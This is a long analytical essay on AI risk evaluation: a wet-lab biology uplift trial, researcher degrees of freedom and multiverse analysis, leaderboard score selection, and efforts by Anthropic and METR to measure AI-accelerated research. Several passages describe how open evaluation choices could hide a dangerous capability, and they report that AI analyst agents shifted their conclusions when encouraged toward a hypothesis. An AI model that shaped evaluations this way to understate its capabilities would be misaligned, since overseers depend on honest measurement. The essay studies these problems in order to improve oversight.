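The step-by-step results are also less conclusive than 21 out of 22 suggests, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so one capable participant can add to the count at every step. A separate analysis by Hong and colleagues considers only how far each person got. For the four tasks it covered, the estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%. This is reasonable evidence of some help, though not necessarily enough for anyone to finish a task.

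Averaging the tasks also hides a surprising pattern. Before the trial, the team had used pilot work to estimate how much the models would help with each core task:

| Core task | Uplift assumed in planning | Uplift observed |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 5 points | 13.6 points |
| Assembling DNA | 27 points | −2.8 points |
| Producing the virus | 21 points | 6.3 points |

More than half of the controls managed to grow cells, even though the task depends heavily on hands-on technique, which people often assume is hard to learn from text. The models also seemed to help most on this task. The team had expected them to help most with assembling DNA, because it starts with a planning problem that people can solve at a computer. All these estimates are uncertain, and participants could choose which tasks to work on, but the pattern is still hard to explain if poor manual skill was the main obstacle.

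Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while controls became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about the trial before anyone knew the results, though the trial had already begun. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for finishing all three core tasks:

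| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the beginners more than the other groups did, whether or not the beginners had AI. People who know the work well may have forgotten how hard it is to start. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

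The trial contradicts the forecasters' estimate of uplift if uplift is measured as a difference in success rates, but not if it is measured as a ratio. Their overall medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.25. The trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes a 15-point gain. But its interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so the models could still have more than doubled the success rate, as the medians imply. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed.

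Parry and colleagues also asked about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. A small change makes sense because the trial tested only one of the obstacles an attacker would face and measured its main outcome imprecisely.

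The forecasters said they would react more strongly to a positive result. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that about 7% of the people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models.

### What the transcripts showed

Critics had attributed the trial's null result either to beginners' lack of practical skills that no text could teach, or to models that were not yet good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, November 2026) looked for evidence in the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks.

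They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the hands-on stage.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. This was like the harvester manufacturer crediting a beginner with finding the fault because one of the ten parts they ordered was the broken one. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong method, which left only 29 who could have succeeded.

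| What happened to the 77 people with models | Original coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Had a plan that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Under the original coding, 56 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Under the new coding, only 29 had a workable plan, which raises the success rate to 41%. On the new coding, bad plans stopped more people than hands-on failures did. This weakens the view that practical skill was the main barrier, because good advice could have helped someone avoid a bad plan without improving their practical skills.

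The flaws in these plans came at least partly from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that they frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with access to a model requested materials sooner than the control group but did not request the correct ones any sooner.

The 41% figure is probably a high estimate of what the others could have achieved with a good plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed at the laboratory work anyway. Coding only the last attempt may also exaggerate the role of planning. Someone who started with the right pieces, failed because of poor technique, and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure. And 17 people with workable plans still did not succeed, so practical difficulties remained.

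Even perfect planning might not have changed the trial's main result. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had workable plans and 41% of them succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would then have completed the DNA task, instead of 12, compared with 14 of the 76 controls (a count inferred from Hong and colleagues' figures). If the number who finished all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have been about eight instead of four, compared with five controls. That difference would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

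The figures of 56 and 29 also describe only people with models. Testing whether the models gave worse guidance than the internet would require coding the controls' notebooks the same way. Bad plans may have been common in both groups, in which case the models only failed to prevent a mistake that beginners make anyway.

Nine days before it published the analysis, SecureBio had taken a position on practical skills in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. In it, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that people overrate tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down, as a defence against bioweapons. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. Mak also worked on the analysis. This does not undermine the notebook counts, but it is a reason for someone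 with a different view to repeat the coding.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes the mid-2025 models made. The newer models also cope much better with badly written prompts, which matters because beginners often don't know what information to include. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that future trials could find greater uplift. They studied the quality of the advice, so it would take another trial to show how many more beginners can act on it. Still, their finding is a reason to think the forecasters' 7% for a trial in 2026 may be too low.

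### Where the differences come from

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Experts wrote the benchmark questions and included the information needed to answer them. In the computer study, beginners had to use the models to answer similar questions, and they often did worse than the models alone. In the laboratory study, participants had to come up with their own questions and carry out the answers by hand.

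The participants differed too. Most of the ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had no scientific training, so they had a lot of room to improve. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants were in biological fields, although none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could get further without a model's help, particularly with eight weeks to watch videos and try again. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get more from the models. It is unclear how much this matters, because participants in the laboratory trial who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

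The laboratory trial could not settle whether models gave modest help because it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. This low power does not explain the whole gap between the studies, because accuracy in the computer study rose about 3.4 times, above the upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial. The models probably had a smaller effect on finishing laboratory work than on answering questions.

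Model errors help explain why the benchmark and the transcripts give different answers. The models scored 49.2% in molecular biology and, working alone, averaged 41.1% on a test about working with human pathogens, where experts scored 31.0%. They beat the experts but were still wrong more than half the time. An expert may recognise a bad answer and ask again, but a beginner may act on it. If a project depends on three independent decisions and a model gets each right half the time, it will get all three right only one time in eight.

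The two written tests are weaker evidence of risk than two independent tests would be, because Zhang and colleagues used questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio staff worked on their study. The laboratory trial did not depend on those questions, although its team used benchmark scores to choose the models.

### What one study alone would have suggested

A decision-maker who saw only the benchmark would have learned that o3 could outperform most specialists, and would have had good reason to add safeguards but no evidence about whether beginners could use its advice.

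The computer study alone would have made the danger seem more immediate, because real beginners improved so much. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Although the participants did no laboratory work, a reader could easily have concluded from these results that beginners with AI were now as capable as experts.

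The laboratory trial ruled out a gain of ten percentage points or more for the models, tasks and participants it studied, but not a five-point gain or a doubling of the success rate. Whether its main result supports the conclusion that models didn't help and safeguards could wait therefore depends on how large a gain would worry a developer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

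The transcripts alone would have suggested that bad advice held beginners back in 2025 and that newer models would help them more, but not how much more.

Righetti thinks the trial showed that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He still advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards can take months to develop. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and the transcript analysis followed in November. A developer that waited for all four kinds of evidence could have explained the mid-2025 models' performance much better, but more than a year late, when people were already using newer models that no longer made some of the same mistakes.

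## Researcher degrees of freedom in risk evaluation

Researcher degrees of freedom are reasonable decisions about design, analysis and reporting that nobody has fixed beforehand and that can change the result. For example, when researchers re-coded the laboratory notebooks, they counted 29 beginners with a workable DNA plan instead of 56, without repeating the experiment.

### From 5% to 61%

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which reports statistically significant evidence for an impossible effect, that listening to a song made people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p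 = 0.040). The participants were real and the statistics were legitimate, but Simmons and colleagues got the result by taking liberties that psychologists often took and seldom reported.

A conventional test accepts a 5% chance of such a false positive. To measure how the liberties affect that rate, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 sets of random data, usually with 20 people in each of two groups, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

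| Liberty | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 people per group and, if nothing shows, add 10 more and test again | 7.7% |
| Analyse the data with or without gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report all of them or any two | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of the time. The first liberty in the table also involves three tests, but its false positive rate is only 9.5% because the tests overlap. All four liberties together raise the false positive rate as much as about 18 independent tests would.

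Testing the data repeatedly while collecting it produces more false positives than people might expect. Someone who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding one more to each group, and stops at 50 per group will find a false effect 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues attribute selective analysis choices to ambiguity and the wish for a result, not dishonesty. They looked at about 30 papers that measured reaction times and found that the cut-offs for discarding responses as "too slow" ranged from one second to five. None of these cut-offs is clearly wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the result they want.

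### One test can be enough

A researcher who ran only one analysis may feel safe from this criticism. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why they might not be. Write y for the data, T for the test, and φ for the choices behind it, such as whom to exclude. Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures:

- T(y): there is only one possible test;
- T(y; φ): the researcher picks one of several tests before seeing the data;
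- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data;
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

They think most researchers follow the third procedure. When critics point out the problem, these researchers think they are being accused of following the fourth and defend themselves as if they had followed the second.

Suppose the harvester model is useless, and the manufacturer's engineers look over the trial results before analysing them. The gap between the groups is clearest among beginners under 40. The engineers find this plausible because younger people are used to chatbots, so they run a single test on the under-40s. If the gap had been clearest among older beginners, they would have reasoned that older people needed more help and tested them instead. Their false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%, the same as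 if they had tested both age groups and reported the better result.

Capability evaluators can bias their results by looking for bugs only when a score surprises them. If a strong model scores surprisingly low, they read the transcripts, find a broken tool, fix it and rerun the test. If the score is about what they expected, they don't check, and any broken tool stays broken. Each repair is correct, but the scores drift towards what the evaluators expected.

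### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers have measured how much honest choices can change a result by giving many analysts the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams had records on 146,028 pairs of players and referees, and used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards for dark-skinned players) to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the differences.

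No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the 29 analyses together give good reason to believe in a modest association. A reader who saw only one of them might conclude that there was no association, or a very large one.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams a vaguer question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models from the same international survey. Just over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions, since some drew two. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it.

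Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread by analysing the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. The decisions they identified as important accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%. They could not explain 95.2% of the variance. If risk evaluations are similar, a list of the main choices in a system card may not be enough to explain why two evaluations disagree.

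Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, because they had two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering matters as different as pensions and housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they meant to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point also applies to risk evaluations. "Does this model help beginners make biological weapons?" is several questions, and a precise threat model would remove some of the disagreement before anyone ran a test.

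These studies took a great deal of coordination. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents built on four language models from 2025. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The datasets included the red-card data and data from METR's first trial with programmers. A separate AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%), and the conclusions of the analyses that passed still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

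Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points on data about political views and by 66 points on METR's data. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the strongest encouragement, but the shift persisted among those it passed. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. An expert might have rejected more analyses than the auditor, which was itself a language model. However, METR's data came from a randomised trial and the agents were told exactly what to estimate, which should have left them less freedom than most evaluators have.

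### The open choices in a risk evaluation

A risk evaluation involves at least ten such choices. Each has already changed a result in one of the real or invented cases above.

| Open choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Method | Mid-2025 models beat most virologists on a written test but gave beginners no clear benefit in a laboratory |
| Task set | In that laboratory trial, the uplift was 13.6 points for growing cells and −2.8 points for assembling DNA |
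| Configuration | Anthropic's September model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its public safeguards and 60.9% with looser ones |
| Budget | A limit of 5 million tokens instead of 64,000 added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam |
| Grader | Two graders, each right 80% of the time, can measure a true attack success rate of 50% as 46% or 60% |
| Baseline | Letting the harvester controls phone a mechanic cut the uplift from 10 points to 2 |
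| Exclusions | Leaving out the controls who went home early cut it from 10 points to 5 |
| Stopping point | At Los Alamos, the success rate with the model was 3 times the control group's after one attempt and 1.33 times after two |
| Aggregation | A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 50 |
| Threshold | "Significantly help" and "functionally substitute" count the same expert ratings differently |

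With only two options for each choice, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible evaluations of one model.

Evaluators could not run 1,024 uplift trials, but they could run many automated tests. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the danger of selective reporting depends on how flexible an experiment is and how much it costs to repeat. Experiments with people are flexible, but their expense limits how often researchers can repeat them. Ordinary benchmarks are cheap but leave fewer choices open. Experiments with AI agents are both cheap and flexible, and published papers usually don't mention the discarded versions.

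Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 versions of one experiment, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have reported that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. She points out that the researcher could even have picked three models from different families that all showed the effect and presented them as a robustness check. Readers might mistake this for triangulation, although the models would agree because the researcher had selected them that way.

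### Forty-eight evaluations of one model

Suppose the harvester manufacturer tests a new model on a harder quiz to find out whether it diagnoses faults as well as a mechanic. The engineers can defend four tool set-ups, three computing budgets, two grading rules and two baselines, which makes

4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 evaluations.

The strict grading rule rejects answers in the wrong format and gives these scores (all invented):

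| Tools | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| Service manual | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| Manual and parts database | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Manual, database and photographs | 56% | 62% | 66% |

The lenient rule accepts answers in any format and raises every score by 8 points. The average mechanic scores 55% and an experienced one 65%. People marked the mechanics' answers by hand, so the format rule does not affect their scores.

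The engineers could truthfully report that the model scored 40%, well below the average mechanic, or that it scored 74% and beat experienced ones. To avoid having to pick, they can report how many of the evaluations cross the threshold:

| Grading | Reaches the average mechanic | Reaches the experienced mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Lenient | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model reaches the threshold in 22 of the 48 evaluations, or 46%. A good report would also state the range of scores, 40% to 74%, and identify the choices that affect the result most. Tools have the largest effect here, since the model reaches the threshold in 1 of 12 evaluations without tools and in 9 of 12 with all of them. The budget has a smaller effect, with the model reaching the threshold in 4 of 16 evaluations at the small budget and 11 of 16 at the large one.

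The 46% is a share of the options the engineers thought of, not the probability that the model is as good as a mechanic. The engineers had no reason to consider those options equally realistic. If every beginner would have the service manual, the evaluations without tools are irrelevant, and the share becomes 21 of 36, or 58%.

### Multiverse analysis and its black holes

The engineers have done a small multiverse analysis, a method that Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. Researchers using it list the reasonable options for each choice, run every combination, and report all the results.

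In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalyzed an earlier study co-written by Cassee. The study examined how automated building and testing of code affects the way programmers review one another's work. Cassee and Feldt identified nine decisions in it that each had at least one defensible alternative, which gave 3,072 combinations. Only six reproduced the published results, and changing any one of the nine decisions could alter the conclusion. They left out options they considered plainly wrong, such as a statistical test whose assumptions the data did not meet.

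The usual objection concerns how researchers decide what to leave out. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most multiverse analyses do not justify their alternatives, and that an uncurated one can become an analytic "black hole". The harvester engineers could add a fifth set-up in which the model has the manual for the wrong machine. If all 12 of its evaluations fell below the threshold, the share crossing it would drop from 46% to 37% (22 of 60), although nobody had learned anything about the model. A developer could hide a danger this way while still reporting every result.

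In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 language models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups that he considered equally defensible. The set-ups varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. In 24 set-ups, a program read the model's written answer. In the other two, it took the option whose wording the model rated most probable.

One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. Four of the 12 models came first in at least one set-up, but two of them won 24 of the 26 set-ups between them, usually by a wide margin. The other two won one set-up each, one by a single question and the other by three.

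The scoring method had the largest effect. Blind guessing would score 25%, so a set-up that gives 31% to a model capable of 89% has probably failed to detect what the model knows. Parupudi defends the probability method because widely used evaluation software applies it by default, but that does not make it suitable for supporting every claim. If the questions had concerned a dangerous subject, using the 31% score to rule out the danger would have been indefensible.

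One response to the objection is to ask other people which options are reasonable. Balaji and colleagues describe a procedure by Heyman and colleagues in which independent raters judge whether different analyses are equivalent. For a risk evaluation, specialists in the relevant kind of attack could rate the set-ups before anyone sees the scores.

A multiverse analysis can also list too few decisions. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts fell outside the categories prepared for them, and that at least one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. Similarly, Breznau and colleagues could explain far less of the variance among real teams than in 2,304 models they simulated themselves, where 23 decisions explained just over 16%. The range of results in a multiverse analysis therefore probably understates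 how much independent evaluators would disagree.

Even an incomplete range may help readers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues showed 48 people AI-written analyses of a question in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026). People who saw a single extreme analysis moved their opinions towards it and rarely suggested alternatives. Those who saw several analyses relied less on the extreme one and ended closer to the median result. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little, so a system card might need only a few well-chosen alternatives, provided the developer did not choose them for their results.

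### Selection on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

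Singh and colleagues tested whether this matters by entering one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, and that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows.

Arena is right about the noise, but selecting the best score turns noise into an advantage. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of roughly 11. If a developer enters N equally good versions with independent errors and publishes the highest score, the expected inflation is

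11 × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws).

That is about 6 points for two versions, 17 for ten and 22 for 27. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from testing many of them is genuine, and a developer has good reason to release the best one. The published score will still tend to overstate that version's performance unless the developer tests it again.

Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. This stops a developer from publishing one version's score and releasing another, but it does not by itself correct for choosing the highest of several scores.

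### What changes when the claim is about danger

The 61% figure does not apply to most risk evaluations, because evaluators rarely test for statistical significance. They more often compare a score with a threshold or ask experts for a judgement. Open choices can still decide the outcome. In the harvester example, where chance played no part, they moved the score from 40% to 74%.

The tempting result may also be the opposite one. Simmons and colleagues worried about researchers who want to find an effect, but a developer that wants to release a model may prefer a null result. Suppose a model is dangerous and a trial measures four independent outcomes, each with 80% power. If the developer names one outcome in advance, it has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If it can report whichever outcome shows nothing, the chance is

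1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

A developer may be able to get a null result simply by recruiting fewer people, using a bare prompt, or giving the red team one afternoon, without trying several analyses. There would then be no discarded analyses to disclose, so outsiders need to know how much effort went into the test as well as how many versions the developer ran.

Not everyone involved prefers a null result. An outside evaluator may get more attention for an alarming one. Developers want high scores on tests of general ability, so a company could gain from a high score in programming and a low score in hacking, though the two draw on many of the same skills. If the company gave its model a much larger computing budget on the programming test than on the hacking test, outsiders would have good reason to ask why.

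The largest difference is that elicitation studies often aim to find the best result, whereas in psychology it is a fault to run many analyses and report the most striking one. If the manufacturer claims that no set-up available to a beginner can match an experienced mechanic, a single realistic set-up that scores 74% refutes the claim, even if every other set-up falls short. The search would be misleading only if the manufacturer presented the 74% as typical, or the 40% as the model's limit.

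Evaluators still have to allow for luck in the highest score. Suppose the quiz has 300 questions and 12 set-ups each have a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would be about 4 points too high on average. The overestimate would be smaller if the set-ups tend to miss the same questions. This overestimate errs on the safe side when the manufacturer wants to rule the danger out. Before concluding that the danger exists, the manufacturer should retest the highest-scoring set-up on new questions.

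## Measuring AI-accelerated research: how access and measure changed the verdict

Choices of method also affected the verdict on another danger, that AI might speed up AI development. If each model helps build the next one sooner, there is less time to test models and prepare safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this acceleration. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR gave several answers on whether the company had reached it, ranging from "not yet" to "yes".

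### The comparison nobody can run

The quantity of interest is a ratio:

A = (pace of progress with AI) / (pace of progress without AI).

Anthropic can estimate the top half from its records. Nobody can observe the bottom half, because there is only one Anthropic and its researchers use AI. An uplift trial would have to take AI away from a random half of them for months, and METR's trials had problems even though they asked programmers to give up much less. The two groups would also share computers and discoveries, so the trial would be more informative about individual researchers than about the company's pace.

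The other standard methods have different gaps. A benchmark shows whether a model can do a task that someone has already specified, which may not be the task that was holding research up. Evaluators are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, even in public models.

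An elicitation study fits the question better than red-teaming, because red-teaming mostly tests whether a hostile user can get past a model's refusals, and here the user is the developer. But an outsider with ten days of access is unlikely to get as much out of a model as a company that builds its own tools around it and uses it every day.

Evaluators can measure a different ratio more easily:

G = (pace of progress now) / (pace of progress in an earlier period).

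G can be calculated from records alone, but it includes the effects of everything that has changed since the earlier period, such as hiring and extra computing power. If a company doubled its pace by doubling its staff, G would be 2 and A might be 1. When Anthropic concluded in July that Claude Opus 5 fell short of the threshold, it wrote of "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which is closer to A.

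### What evaluators measure instead

One substitute is a small piece of real research. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. It also used a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Models do best when they have a clear score, as they do in the speedrun. The speedrun alone would not have shown the weaknesses METR saw in June, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended task.

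Output records are another source of evidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from the growth in Anthropic's code output that AI had plausibly more than doubled what its researchers could do. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work other than coding, and this work needs a fixed amount of code. Then even instant coding could only double the amount of code the company produces, so a much larger rise suggests the other work has sped up too. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the amount of code is fixed, since people may write more code for each idea when it is easier to write. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

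Staff surveys are easy to run but are the least reliable of these measures. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on one. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and questions whose framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The rest of the February evidence included internal test suites and monitoring, which METR noted were not public.

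A later poll produced a far more dramatic number. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that staff voted in informal Slack polls in October, using emoji reactions, and said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it is right, it does not mean that the company improves its models 12 times faster. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

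overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

With s = 12 and f = 0.55, the overall speed-up is about 2. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the other 45%, perhaps waiting for training runs, would limit the overall speed-up to about 2.2. A company can therefore see a twelvefold speed-up on the tasks AI helps with but only a twofold speed-up overall.

Interviews can show how a speed-up happens. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress. About fifteen interviews cannot establish how much each cause contributed, but the second answer is a reminder that G and A can differ.

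Anthropic has also used its own models to rate who does its research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Such ratings can cover far more work than people have time to read. But a Claude model rating Claude's work may miss the same errors, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Some of the 26% may be work that people would have finished just as quickly, or would never have thought worth doing.

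### August puts a number on the question

In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed, but based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. It objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a large acceleration of research well short of full automation, which could also be dangerous.

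Anthropic never came close to concluding that AI had fully automated its research. In July, it considered whether Opus 5 could substitute for its researchers and found that it was "not close" to doing so. It also considered whether Opus 5 had dramatically accelerated their work. In the August risk report, the important question was whether AI had doubled the pace of research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also highlighted the signs of acceleration, along with an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

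METR later read a private version of the report. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an estimate from one leading indicator, and got 1.97.

The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but it was badly incomplete, since a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

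### September finds progress on trend

On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was "in line with current trends". It drew on a list of ways the model falls short of researchers, an internal test called CoBench, several measures of acceleration, and a combined benchmark score. It said METR's external testing was consistent with this.

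Being on trend is a weak reason to think that a model is below a threshold, because steady progress can cross the threshold without departing from the trend. The trend could also have steepened already, and a model exactly on the steeper line would not be flagged.

METR's agreement added less evidence than it seemed to. METR had ten business days of API access to the model, the kind paying developers use, and ran a small number of its own tests. But it based its assessment primarily on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. If Anthropic's benchmark scores were misleading, both assessments would have been wrong in the same way.

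Three weeks later, METR (2026) assessed two claims for Claude Opus 5.5: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR said it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

The next day, 23 September, METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, based mainly on the budget speedrun, a questionnaire and a researcher interview. It was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. The observations were not public until 9 November, when Anthropic published the model's system card. By then METR had finished a much deeper investigation, and it referred readers to that instead.

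### November looks inside the company

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use, but did not ask to try the models themselves.

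Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or by 3. This is G, and the public part of the evidence for it comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the slopes:

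G = (AECI points per month since October 2025) / (AECI points per month before).

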